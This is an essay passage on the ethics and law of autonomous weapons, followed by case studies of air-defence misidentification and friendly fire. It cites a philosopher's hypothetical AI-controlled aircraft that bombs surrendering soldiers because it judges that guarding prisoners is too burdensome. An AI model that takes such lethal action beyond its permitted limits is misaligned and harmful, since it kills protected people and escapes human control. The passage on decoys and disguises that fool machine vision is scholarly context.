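The idea that an army shouldn't kill needlessly is old. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood quotes St Augustine, who held that a soldier should kill an enemy in battle out of necessity, not by his own will. Supporters of killer robots say that they will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and take more risks. Wood accepts these claims and concludes from them that such a robot would hardly ever need to kill. Armies win by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whatever the reason. A robot that can hit whatever it aims at could shoot an insurgent through the knee and leave him for the police.

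Wood thinks the law supports the same conclusion. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, says that disabling enemy soldiers is enough for victory. Wood argues that a robot built to kill would be unlawful if one built to wound would be as effective. He acknowledges that these treaties don't oblige a soldier to aim at the legs. But he regards a robot as a weapon, not a soldier, so the way it aims is part of its design.

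Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen who favours autonomous weapons, doesn't accept this reading. He agrees that disabling a combatant is always better than killing him, but says that the law doesn't require it. Wood concedes that the principle of necessity would not forbid killing if it brought a real military advantage, but he would make the state prove that advantage before it deployed the weapon.

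Wood's robot also differs from Canning's. It selects a person and shoots him in the leg, which the materiel-only rule forbids, and Wood accepts that such a wound can kill if medical help comes late. His argument supports sparing lives but not the distinction between targeting things and targeting people, because a machine that follows the rule could still kill a tank crew, while one that breaks it could leave a man with only a limp.

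Whether sparing people leads to a better peace depends on the war. Wood cites the US Army and Marine Corps manual on counterinsurgency, which stresses reducing violence and giving captured insurgents fair trials. An army fighting insurgents needs the goodwill of local people. In a war between states, a soldier who loses his rifle can get another and return to the fight, which may prolong the war. Heller warns that choosing not to kill when killing is lawful can have unintended consequences that make war less humane. The case for disarming is therefore stronger when the weapon is hard to replace, like a radar or a missile launcher, or when its user can be detained.

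### Who runs the risk

Canning's claim about risk has wide support. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, writes that a robot doesn't need to shoot first and ask questions later, because it doesn't have to protect itself. Wood gives the example of a child with a toy gun. Nobody can expect a soldier to walk up for a closer look, because he would be an easy target, but a commander can send a robot.

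Some philosophers think this obliges states to use such machines. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA, argues that a state must not expose its troops to needless danger, so it would have to deploy autonomous weapons once they obeyed the laws of war as well as human-operated systems do on average.

However, a robot steered by radio has no life to lose either. The argument from risk supports sending an uncrewed machine, but it doesn't show that the machine should choose its own targets. The essay partly answers this objection by counting moral and psychological harm, which drone operators can suffer, as well as death. But Canning wanted operators to keep control of attacks on people, which are the attacks most likely to trouble them afterwards.

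### The rifleman who keeps his rifle

Suppose a robot finds a man with a military rifle at the edge of a village. It stops 30 metres away and tells him, in what it takes to be his language, to put the rifle down and step back within 30 seconds. If he does, the robot destroys the rifle and nobody gets hurt. He hasn't necessarily surrendered, and if he walks back to his unit, a robot that never targets people has to let him go.

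If a gunman shoots at a robot rather than a soldier, the army may lose an expensive machine. A soldier under fire could kill him in self-defence, but that justification does not apply to a robot, which has no life to defend. If he points his rifle at villagers, however, somebody may have to kill him within seconds. If a rule reserves that decision for an operator, the villagers could die before the operator makes it.

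The hardest outcome is that he does nothing. He may have refused, but there are other explanations:

- **He didn't hear or understand.** Shellfire may have deafened him, or the robot may have used the wrong language. An attack would then kill a man who never had the choice that was supposed to make it fair.
- **He can't comply.** He may be lying wounded on top of the rifle, or his own officer may be ready to shoot him if he drops it. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that a computer may find it very hard to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush.
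- **He is a civilian.** In many war zones, according to Sparrow, carrying a weapon is a matter of male honour. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes from Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, still protects him. Ignoring a robot doesn't make him a fighter.

The more soldiers obey the warning, the less the robot can infer from a soldier's failure to obey it. Imagine 100 enemy soldiers with rifles, of whom 20 can't hear the warning or comply with it. If half of the other 80 put their rifles down, 60 soldiers are still armed, and a third of them never refused to disarm. If 70 of the 80 put their rifles down, only 30 soldiers are still armed, but two-thirds of them never refused.

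Heller would reply that the law goes by what people visibly do. A soldier who wants to surrender hasn't surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, and software could learn to recognise both. That would help the robot see that a man has complied, but not help with a man who can't raise his hands.

The robot can at least wait, repeat itself, try gestures and move closer. If the man still holds the rifle, destroying it will probably kill him, so a person should make the decision. Wood proposes the same arrangement, in which the robot acts alone unless it may need to kill, in which case it asks a human overseer.

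Sparrow has two objections to machines that refer morally difficult cases to a human operator. The first is that they lose the speed and the independence from radio links that made autonomy attractive. The second is that recognising a morally difficult case takes as much judgement as resolving it, so a machine that can't resolve such cases can't recognise them either. The materiel-only rule avoids some of the second problem, because a robot can be ordered to call an operator whenever it detects somebody holding the weapon, without having to judge whether the case is difficult. The first objection still applies, and if the link is down the robot should leave the weapon alone.

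### The threat behind the offer

A critic could say that disarming soldiers isn't really an alternative to killing them. If soldiers learn that the robot never harms a man who keeps his rifle, they will all keep theirs. They will give up their rifles only if they believe that refusing may get them killed, so the robot disarms them by threatening their lives.

The threat of lethal force backs the demand to disarm, but it also backs police arrests. Wood compares the fight against insurgents to a police raid on a mafia hideout, where the officers carry guns but must try to make arrests. The threat of force does not make those arrests worthless. A soldier who can save his life by giving up his rifle is better off than one who gets no choice, and the army could lawfully kill him without offering one.

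Still, a rifleman who keeps his rifle after the warning has not consented to being killed. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who say they would rather face robots than poorly trained young soldiers. They may be right, but somebody else has forced both dangers on them. If killing the rifleman is justified, it is because he is a combatant, so the warning cannot justify killing a shepherd.

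Under Canning's rule, an operator or the soldiers behind the robot should carry out the threat, and the robot should not do it by shooting at the rifle. None of this arises with an incoming missile or an empty gun position, because there is nobody to persuade.

### Wars that cost the attacker little

Sparrow thinks robotic weapons make war more likely. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their soldiers will be killed, and they have less to fear if they send robots. He also expects governments to use uncrewed systems more aggressively in peacetime, because no pilot is at risk. He says this concern applies to remotely operated drones and other long-range weapons as well as to autonomous ones.

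The materiel-only rule could make the problem worse. A president who would hesitate to bomb a neighbour's barracks might agree to destroy its radars if his advisers promised that nobody on either side would die. The neighbour may still see the attack as an act of war and could respond with weapons that kill people.

Making any single war less deadly is an improvement, but total deaths also depend on how many wars there are. If disarming machines halved the deaths in each war but governments started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by 50 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect. The Blog of the APA essay treats the safety of a state's own soldiers as a reason to deploy these weapons, while Sparrow considers it a danger. Both can be right, since the soldiers benefit once a war has begun, but everyone may suffer if wars begin more easily.

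Wood mentions a related argument by the legal scholar Paul Kahn that when one side runs almost no risk, the fighting is no longer really war and should follow the standards of police work. Those standards would favour Canning's machines over ones that kill, because police try to disarm and arrest people. But they would also require a government to have something like a police officer's reason for being there, which the materiel-only rule doesn't supply.

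### Who answers for a wrongful death

An earlier objection by Sparrow concerns blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

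Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe this even to an enemy, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He then considers three candidates:

1. **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could not have predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
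2. **The commander.** He accepted a risk when he sent the machine, as an artillery officer does when he fires. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less he controls what happens, and the less fair it is to punish him.
3. **The machine.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and nobody knows how to make a machine suffer in a way that would matter to a grieving family.

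Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. Commanders don't fully control child soldiers, because children can make their own decisions, but the children don't understand enough to bear the blame. He concludes that using such machines is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

Other philosophers have proposed ways to fill the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Arkin says that these machines are weapons without moral agency, so a human is always responsible for their use.

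The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the third candidate, the machine. A useful military robot would have to learn from criticism, so its designers would need to give it "machine guilt", a state that registers a wrong act and its seriousness and changes what the robot does next. The robot wouldn't have to feel pain. The essay also cites an experiment in which experimenters secretly controlled a robot called Robovie and had it wrongly tell people they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65% of them held the robot at least partly accountable.

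The blank cheque is the most practical of these ideas for deaths that nobody could have predicted. Blaming the officer is no longer unfair if he agreed to it beforehand. But it tells the family who is responsible without giving them much of a reason why, and a general might sign too easily if he expected never to face a court. Holding a machine guilty seems closer to retraining it than to punishing it. Being annoyed with a robot over a game is also very different from accepting its guilt as an answer to a killing.

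Canning's machine avoids the worst of the problem of assigning blame if its target list is fixed. If it mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and kills the driver, it is reasonable to blame both the officer who chose the area and the officials who accepted the known error rate, much as it would be for a stray shell. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray.

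But Canning also wanted his machines to learn about unfamiliar weapons and share what they learned. If one machine learned from another that a certain kind of trailer was a launcher, and then killed a farmer towing one, it would be much harder to say who had decided that such trailers were targets. Targeting only objects doesn't solve this, because the same question arises whenever a machine kills someone by mistake. An army could avoid the problem by having a named officer approve every addition to the target list.

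### Respect, when the target is a thing

Many people feel that there is something degrading about being killed by a machine, even if it makes no mistakes. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow tries to explain why. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that anything we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person and express an attitude towards him, not just towards the situation. A soldier who decides that a man is a combatant, without a civilian's immunity, has at least considered him as somebody who might have had that immunity. When a robot chooses the target, it may seem that nobody has considered him at all.

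Sparrow then admits that this depends on seeing the robot as the killer, when it could equally be seen as a tool of the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If they can stand in the right relation to their victims, perhaps an officer who launches a robot can too.

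Sparrow's second argument is that respect depends partly on convention, on what people in a society understand by it. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill human beings, and takes it to mean that most people think such killing treats the victims like vermin.

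*Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion, and that if an army could lawfully send soldiers but robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect. This is a convincing reply to the first argument, especially since the cruise missile example was Sparrow's own. It is less convincing against the second, because customs don't have to be consistent to matter, and people may reasonably feel insulted by one way of killing but not by another that does the same damage.

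Neither argument applies to a missile in flight or an empty gun position, because there is nobody to respect or insult. The survey doesn't apply to these cases either, since it found hostility to robots killing people.

Crewed weapons are a harder case, because a machine that looks only for tanks attacks the crew without detecting them, which falls far short of Nagel's requirement. Canning's supporters could answer that Nagel was writing about what we do to people intentionally, and that the crew's deaths are a side effect. That answer relies on the doctrine of double effect, and it is weak when destroying the weapon is almost certain to kill the crew.

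A warning would be a better answer. A machine that tells the crew to get out, and gives them time to do it, conveys its commander's message to people who can understand and act on it. That comes closer to what Nagel wanted than a bomb from a piloted aircraft does. The skeets and homing missiles that armies already use against vehicles give no warning.

### Arkin's alternative

Arkin would let the machine attack people too, if it followed the law better than soldiers do. Wood cites a US military survey from the Iraq war in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, while 4% of the soldiers and 7% of the marines admitted to harming them unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A robot would not be angry or afraid. Arkin adds that it could combine information from more sensors than a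 person can, and could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

He is careful about the timescale. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the profound problems still to solve. He expects such machines to work first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency.

Canning had doubted that anyone could get the bugs out of such software. Sparrow objects more fundamentally that Arkin treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, when whether an attack is excessive depends on its purpose, what else might achieve that purpose, and how the enemy will respond. Sparrow also rejects the comparison with soldiers. If other soldiers usually kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that doesn't excuse a man who negligently kills two. Sparrow's standard is perfection, even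 though people seldom meet it.

A symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal* continued this argument. It began with a 2023 article in which Heller argued that machines will eventually fight more humanely than people, though he doesn't claim they do now. He thinks an army may use an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would. Autonomous weapons could meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, he thinks, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

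Heller's critics Schwarz and Renic reply that the comparison itself is mistaken, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life and the laws of war assume fighters who can. They also accuse him of trusting salesmen. One of his examples, a system that recognises guns with "nearly 95% certainty", came from a company's promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Their own example of real military AI is Project Maven, an American targeting system whose users may approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

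Heller accepts the warning about companies but asks why the source of an error should matter to the civilian it kills. He says soldiers are biased too and are harder to correct, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turn out to be worse than soldiers, and says his critics never state what evidence would change their minds.

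Heller's argument is stronger in principle, at least for anyone who thinks that saving civilians matters most. His critics are more convincing about the present, because a promise that machines will improve doesn't justify using the ones that exist. The Maven example is awkward for both sides. It shows the military putting speed ahead of care in its use of AI, but a person approves every target, and at 80 an hour he has 45 seconds for each.

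Much of this dispute is about machines that select people as targets. Schwarz and Renic say older weapons like the CAPTOR mine are not comparable to the ones that worry them most. But Marta Bo, another critic in the symposium, describes a machine that mistakes a pickup truck for a tank. Heller rightly answers that people make the same mistake, but Canning's machine would also need to avoid it.

If it worked, Arkin's machine would be more humane than Canning's in one respect, because it would hold its fire when a tank crew surrendered. Engineers could combine the two ideas in a machine that never selects people as targets and also holds its fire when it detects a white flag on a tank.

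### A ban, or a limit to things

Sparrow accepts that machines may one day identify submarines, aircraft and tanks more reliably than people can, at least within a defined area. He still wants a treaty against autonomous weapons because of what using them expresses about the people they kill. He compares the campaign for such a treaty to the early campaign against chemical weapons, which many people once considered legitimate. Arkin doubts that states would obey the treaty, and recalls that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. He prefers a moratorium until the machines can meet international standards.

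The scope of a "full ban" depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, find that official definitions stress different features and so lead to different approaches to the ethical problems. A ban using the Pentagon's definition would cover the Phalanx gun. Sparrow's definition excludes Phalanx because it covers only weapons so complex that nobody can be sure what they will attack, or why, even when they work perfectly. A machine that searched the countryside for mortars would probably fall under both definitions.

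*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* takes a position between a ban and Canning's rule. It would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack only objects, but restrict lethal ones and future weapons that might seriously endanger peace and stability. The restriction on future weapons addresses the problem of wars becoming easier to start, which a rule about targets does not.

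The table shows how far the materiel-only rule meets each objection. The middle column assumes that nobody is in or near the weapon.

| Objection | Empty weapon | Crewed or hand-held weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The offer rests on a threat to kill | Answered, because there is nobody to threaten | Untouched |
| Wars become easier to start | Untouched, and possibly worse | Untouched |
| Nobody is responsible for a wrongful death | Weakened, because only a mistake would kill anyone | Untouched, though a fixed target list helps |
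| Being killed by a machine is disrespectful | Answered | Weakened, but only if the crew get a real chance to leave |
| A machine can't tell who has surrendered or is wounded | Answered | Untouched, unless an operator decides |

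## How machines misidentify weapons, and what past errors show

The moral case for disarming an enemy assumes Canning's fourth premise, that machines can recognise weapons and leave other things alone. If a machine mistakes an airliner for a fighter jet and kills everyone aboard, the attack still complies with the materiel-only rule, because the target was an object. Crews and automatic guns have made such mistakes since the 1980s, and the official inquiries are the best evidence of how they happen.

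### What a sensor can tell

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, listed three things that robots lacked and would need to obey the rule of distinction. The first is adequate sensors. Cameras, infrared and lasers may show that something is a human, but not much more. The second is a definition of a civilian that could be coded, since Additional Protocol I says only that a civilian is someone who isn't a combatant. The third is the battlefield awareness and common sense to interpret what the sensors detect.

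A machine that attacks only objects avoids the second problem and much of the first, but it still has the third. Sharkey's example is the radar-hunting Harpy, which he says has only a "weak form of discrimination". The Harpy compares a radar signal with a database and attacks if the signal isn't listed as friendly, wherever the radar is. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article in the *AISB Quarterly*, adds that this discrimination depends on the accuracy of the database. If an ally buys a new radar and nobody updates the list, the ally's radar becomes a target.

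Sharkey's argument has held up better than his forecast that machines might manage some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Drones in Ukraine already use target recognition routinely, but recognising the shape of a tank doesn't show whether anybody is sheltering behind it.

Supporters of the materiel-only rule reply that missiles and warships have much clearer signatures than people do. A ballistic missile flies at several times the speed of sound on a path that no airliner could follow, and a warship's outline and radars are distinctive. This reply is good as far as it goes, but a signature must also be one that nothing harmless shares. A jet coming in to land on an aircraft carrier, like an anti-ship cruise missile, flies low and fairly fast towards a group of ships. In three of the accidents described below, people or computers mistook a friendly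 jet for a missile.

Armed forces seldom publish error rates for their recognition software, but in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. Its developers had trained it on images taken from one angle, and it then had to find several missiles from another. It seemed to be right about 90% of the time, but the true figure was closer to 25%. Newer software is probably much better, but developers can still measure accuracy only on the images they have, and the enemy decides where its missiles will be and what they will look like.

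### Why rare targets produce false alarms

When hostile objects are rare, even a very accurate machine can be wrong about half of the objects it identifies as hostile. Suppose a defence system is tracking 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile, and it flags 99% of the hostile ones and 1% of the rest. That gives 9.9 true alarms (99% of 10) and 9.9 false ones (1% of 990), so half of the alarms are false.

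The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms),

where true alarms are the number of hostile objects times the detection rate, and false alarms are the number of harmless objects times the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and changes the other two figures.

| Hostile objects in 1,000 | Harmless objects wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
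|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The first and last rows describe the same machine, but 92% of its alarms are right in a large attack and only half are right on a quieter day. A captain who turns on automatic fire for a saturation attack and turns it off straight afterwards therefore uses it when its alarms are most reliable. The danger is greatest just after the attack, when the missiles have stopped coming and friendly aircraft are flying home.

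This problem is much harder for Canning's proposal, because a machine searching the countryside would encounter very few weapons among many other objects. Suppose it examines 100,000 objects, including pipes, trailers and farm machinery, and five are mortars. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless objects and the five mortars. For nine in ten alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 180,000 harmless objects.

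A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If two sensors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless objects, both will wrongly flag the same object only once in 10,000 harmless objects. If the machine fires only when both sensors flag an object, 99% of alarms in the first row of the table would be right. But if both checks rely on the same radio, the second won't help when that radio fails.

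### Decoys and disguises

An enemy who knows how the machine recognises weapons can make harmless things look like weapons, or make weapons look harmless. Armies have long used dummy tanks and guns, and NATO pilots bombed some in Kosovo in 1999.

Decoys are meant to cause false alarms, so they lower the share of alarms that are right. In the second row of the table, that share is 91%. If 50 decoys are added and half of them fool the machine, there are 25 more false alarms and the share falls to 28%, even though the machine is no worse at telling ordinary objects from weapons.

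Blowing up an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a missile but harms nobody. If the decoy is beside an occupied house, the attack may kill the people inside without destroying a weapon. The recorder that Canning wanted on board might reveal the trick, but only after the attack.

Disguise can also make a machine miss a real weapon. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its parked bombers. A person would still recognise the aircraft, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane.

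A dummy that fools one machine is likely to fool every machine running the same software. People fall for tricks too, but two gunners may react differently to the same dummy. If the machines also shared what they learned, as Canning wanted, one mistake could spread through the whole force.

### An airliner and a cruiser with the right data

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Its crew also knew the risk of holding fire, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx gun, which wasn't in automatic mode, never fired.

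Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which could draw on the ship's recorded data. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But a sailor had picked up a military code and connected it with the airliner. He had left his equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had just taken off, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. Other sailors called out that the airliner was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

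Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings, and he authorised the launch of two missiles. People judged what the aircraft was and decided to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. Investigators thought stress had led the crew to interpret the data to fit the attack they expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

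The equipment made the mistake easier to make. The large displays in front of the captain didn't show the aircraft's altitude beside its symbol, so someone had to read successive numbers off a smaller screen and work out whether it was climbing. Fogarty recommended changes to the displays, and the Navy later funded years of research into decision-making under stress.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and didn't think it was a threat. He later wrote that he hadn't pressed the point, partly because he assumed the crew of an Aegis cruiser had better information than he did.

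### Two allied aircraft and a radar in 2003

The Patriot errors of the Iraq war began when the system's computer misidentified aircraft. On 23 March 2003, the computer of a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system had sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The battery's crew thought their radar was under attack and had about a minute to respond. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

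A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found several causes. Patriot's criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for that war. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and spent too little time on spotting false alarms. An operator did approve this shot, but he had little information beyond the classification on his screen.

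A day later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was right that a weapon system's radar was tracking him, but he mistook it for an enemy's.

The third accident, on 2 April, came closest to an attack without human approval. Patriot computers displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, perhaps because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

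The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report and considered its nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful. By that count, two of the eleven targets Patriot attacked were allied aircraft. The board pointed out that about 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot fire units had created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very unlikely one could be expected to happen. The base-rate calculation leads to the same conclusion. The board wanted operators to have more control, and thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

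### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

The Phalanx gun's errors happened quickly and at close range. In an exercise off the American east coast in October 1989, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone, as intended. It then fired again at the falling wreckage, because the wreckage still met its criteria for a threat. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. The gun had found the right object, but its rules did not account for the ship behind the target.

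In February 1991, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. The frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun misidentified the chaff as a threat and fired at it. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

The third case, in June 1996, combined human and mechanical error. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri when the ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire before the aircraft was out of range. Phalanx cannot distinguish a tow aircraft from the intended target, so safety depended on the officer's timing.

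### The cruiser that shot at its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's inquiry. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

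The strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, and had reports of more drones in the air (TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes the Navy's summary). The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for another cruise missile.

Two systems should have corrected them. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder sends a code back. Link 16 is a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. IFF had several intermittent faults, including stale data on the displays, and TWZ reports that the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Their screens labelled the jets "unknown", and they believed every friendly aircraft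 had already landed.

Other possible checks were missing too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Its captain was surprised to learn that some of the strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships. The Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, listed the causes as too little integrated training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group.

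Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

Neither account gives the Aegis setting. But the inquiry blamed the captain's decision to shoot, which it found wrong given all the information available to him. This suggests that a person chose to fire, and that Aegis did not fire by itself in Auto-Special. The Navy removed the captain from command the following month. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. One fault was in how Aegis worked with IFF, and a Navy officer told reporters that this fault affected other ships.

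### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected and survived.

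Many people took this to mean that a missile battery on the ground had shot down the jets, and a Patriot-style error would have been plausible. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a similar account from the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited an unnamed American official. Later in the year, a Congressional Research Service count still listed the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire, according to Outlook India's *From Reapers To F-15s*.

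If the suspicion is right, a trained pilot made the same kind of mistake three times in one morning. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first interrogate the other aircraft's transponder, then identify the aircraft by eye if there is no friendly reply. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the defenders were tense, much as the crew of the Vincennes had been.

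An explosion in Bahrain a week later shows how hard it can be even to tell which weapon was involved. The blast on 9 March damaged homes and injured 32 people, including children. The US military blamed an Iranian drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair found no Iranian drone debris and concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood. They thought its explosion had caused most of the damage.

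The Jerusalem Post reports that Bahrain then acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot was involved. Bahrain's government insisted that the interceptor had stopped a drone and saved lives (Reuters' *Bahrain cites air defense role in March 9 Iranian drone incident* (2026)). If there was a drone, the battery identified its target correctly and the people underneath were hurt anyway; otherwise, the incident was another false alarm.

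### Machine error, human error and misplaced trust

The table separates the source of the wrong information from the decision to fire.

| Accident | What went wrong first | Who or what fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Sailors misread correct data | The crew, on the captain's authority | 290 |
| El Paso, 1989 | The gun treated falling wreckage as a threat | The gun | 1 |
| Jarrett, 1991 | The gun took a decoy cloud for a target | The gun | 0 |
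| Yūgiri, 1996 | An officer ordered fire too early | The gun, on his order | 0 |
| Tornado, 2003 | The computer misclassified an aircraft | The crew, trusting the computer | 2 |
| Hornet, 2003 | The computers displayed a false missile | Patriot, after an officer readied it | 1 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 failed, and the watch didn't know | The crew, on the captain's decision | 0 |

In four of the seven cases, mistakes about objects killed a total of 294 people. Each target was a kind of object that the materiel-only rule would let a machine attack. Nobody aimed at a person except by aiming at an aircraft with people in it.

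The Vincennes case is the best argument supporters of automation have. The computer's data were right and the people were wrong, so a simple rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved 290 lives. The Gettysburg case supports the opposite view, because an automatic mode would have lacked the same information the crew lacked and might also have fired at the third jet, which the crew did not fire at.

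The Tornado case is the clearest example of automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated this bias in a 1999 flight simulator experiment. People who had a mostly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

The labels on a display may add to the problem. Sharkey cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected to programmers giving code names like "UNDERSTAND" when it doesn't understand anything. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood. Sharkey was criticising the idea of a robot with "guilt", but the same point applies to a radar screen. An operator who reads "anti-radiation missile" may assume the object is one, when the label means only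 that its speed and course fell within certain limits. Displaying "fast, approaching, no reply to IFF" would give him the same information and a better reason to check again.

Telling operators to be more suspicious of alarms isn't a complete answer, because in a real attack the alarm is usually right and hesitation can sink the ship. Members of the Stark's crew died because nobody fired.

### What a supervisor can correct

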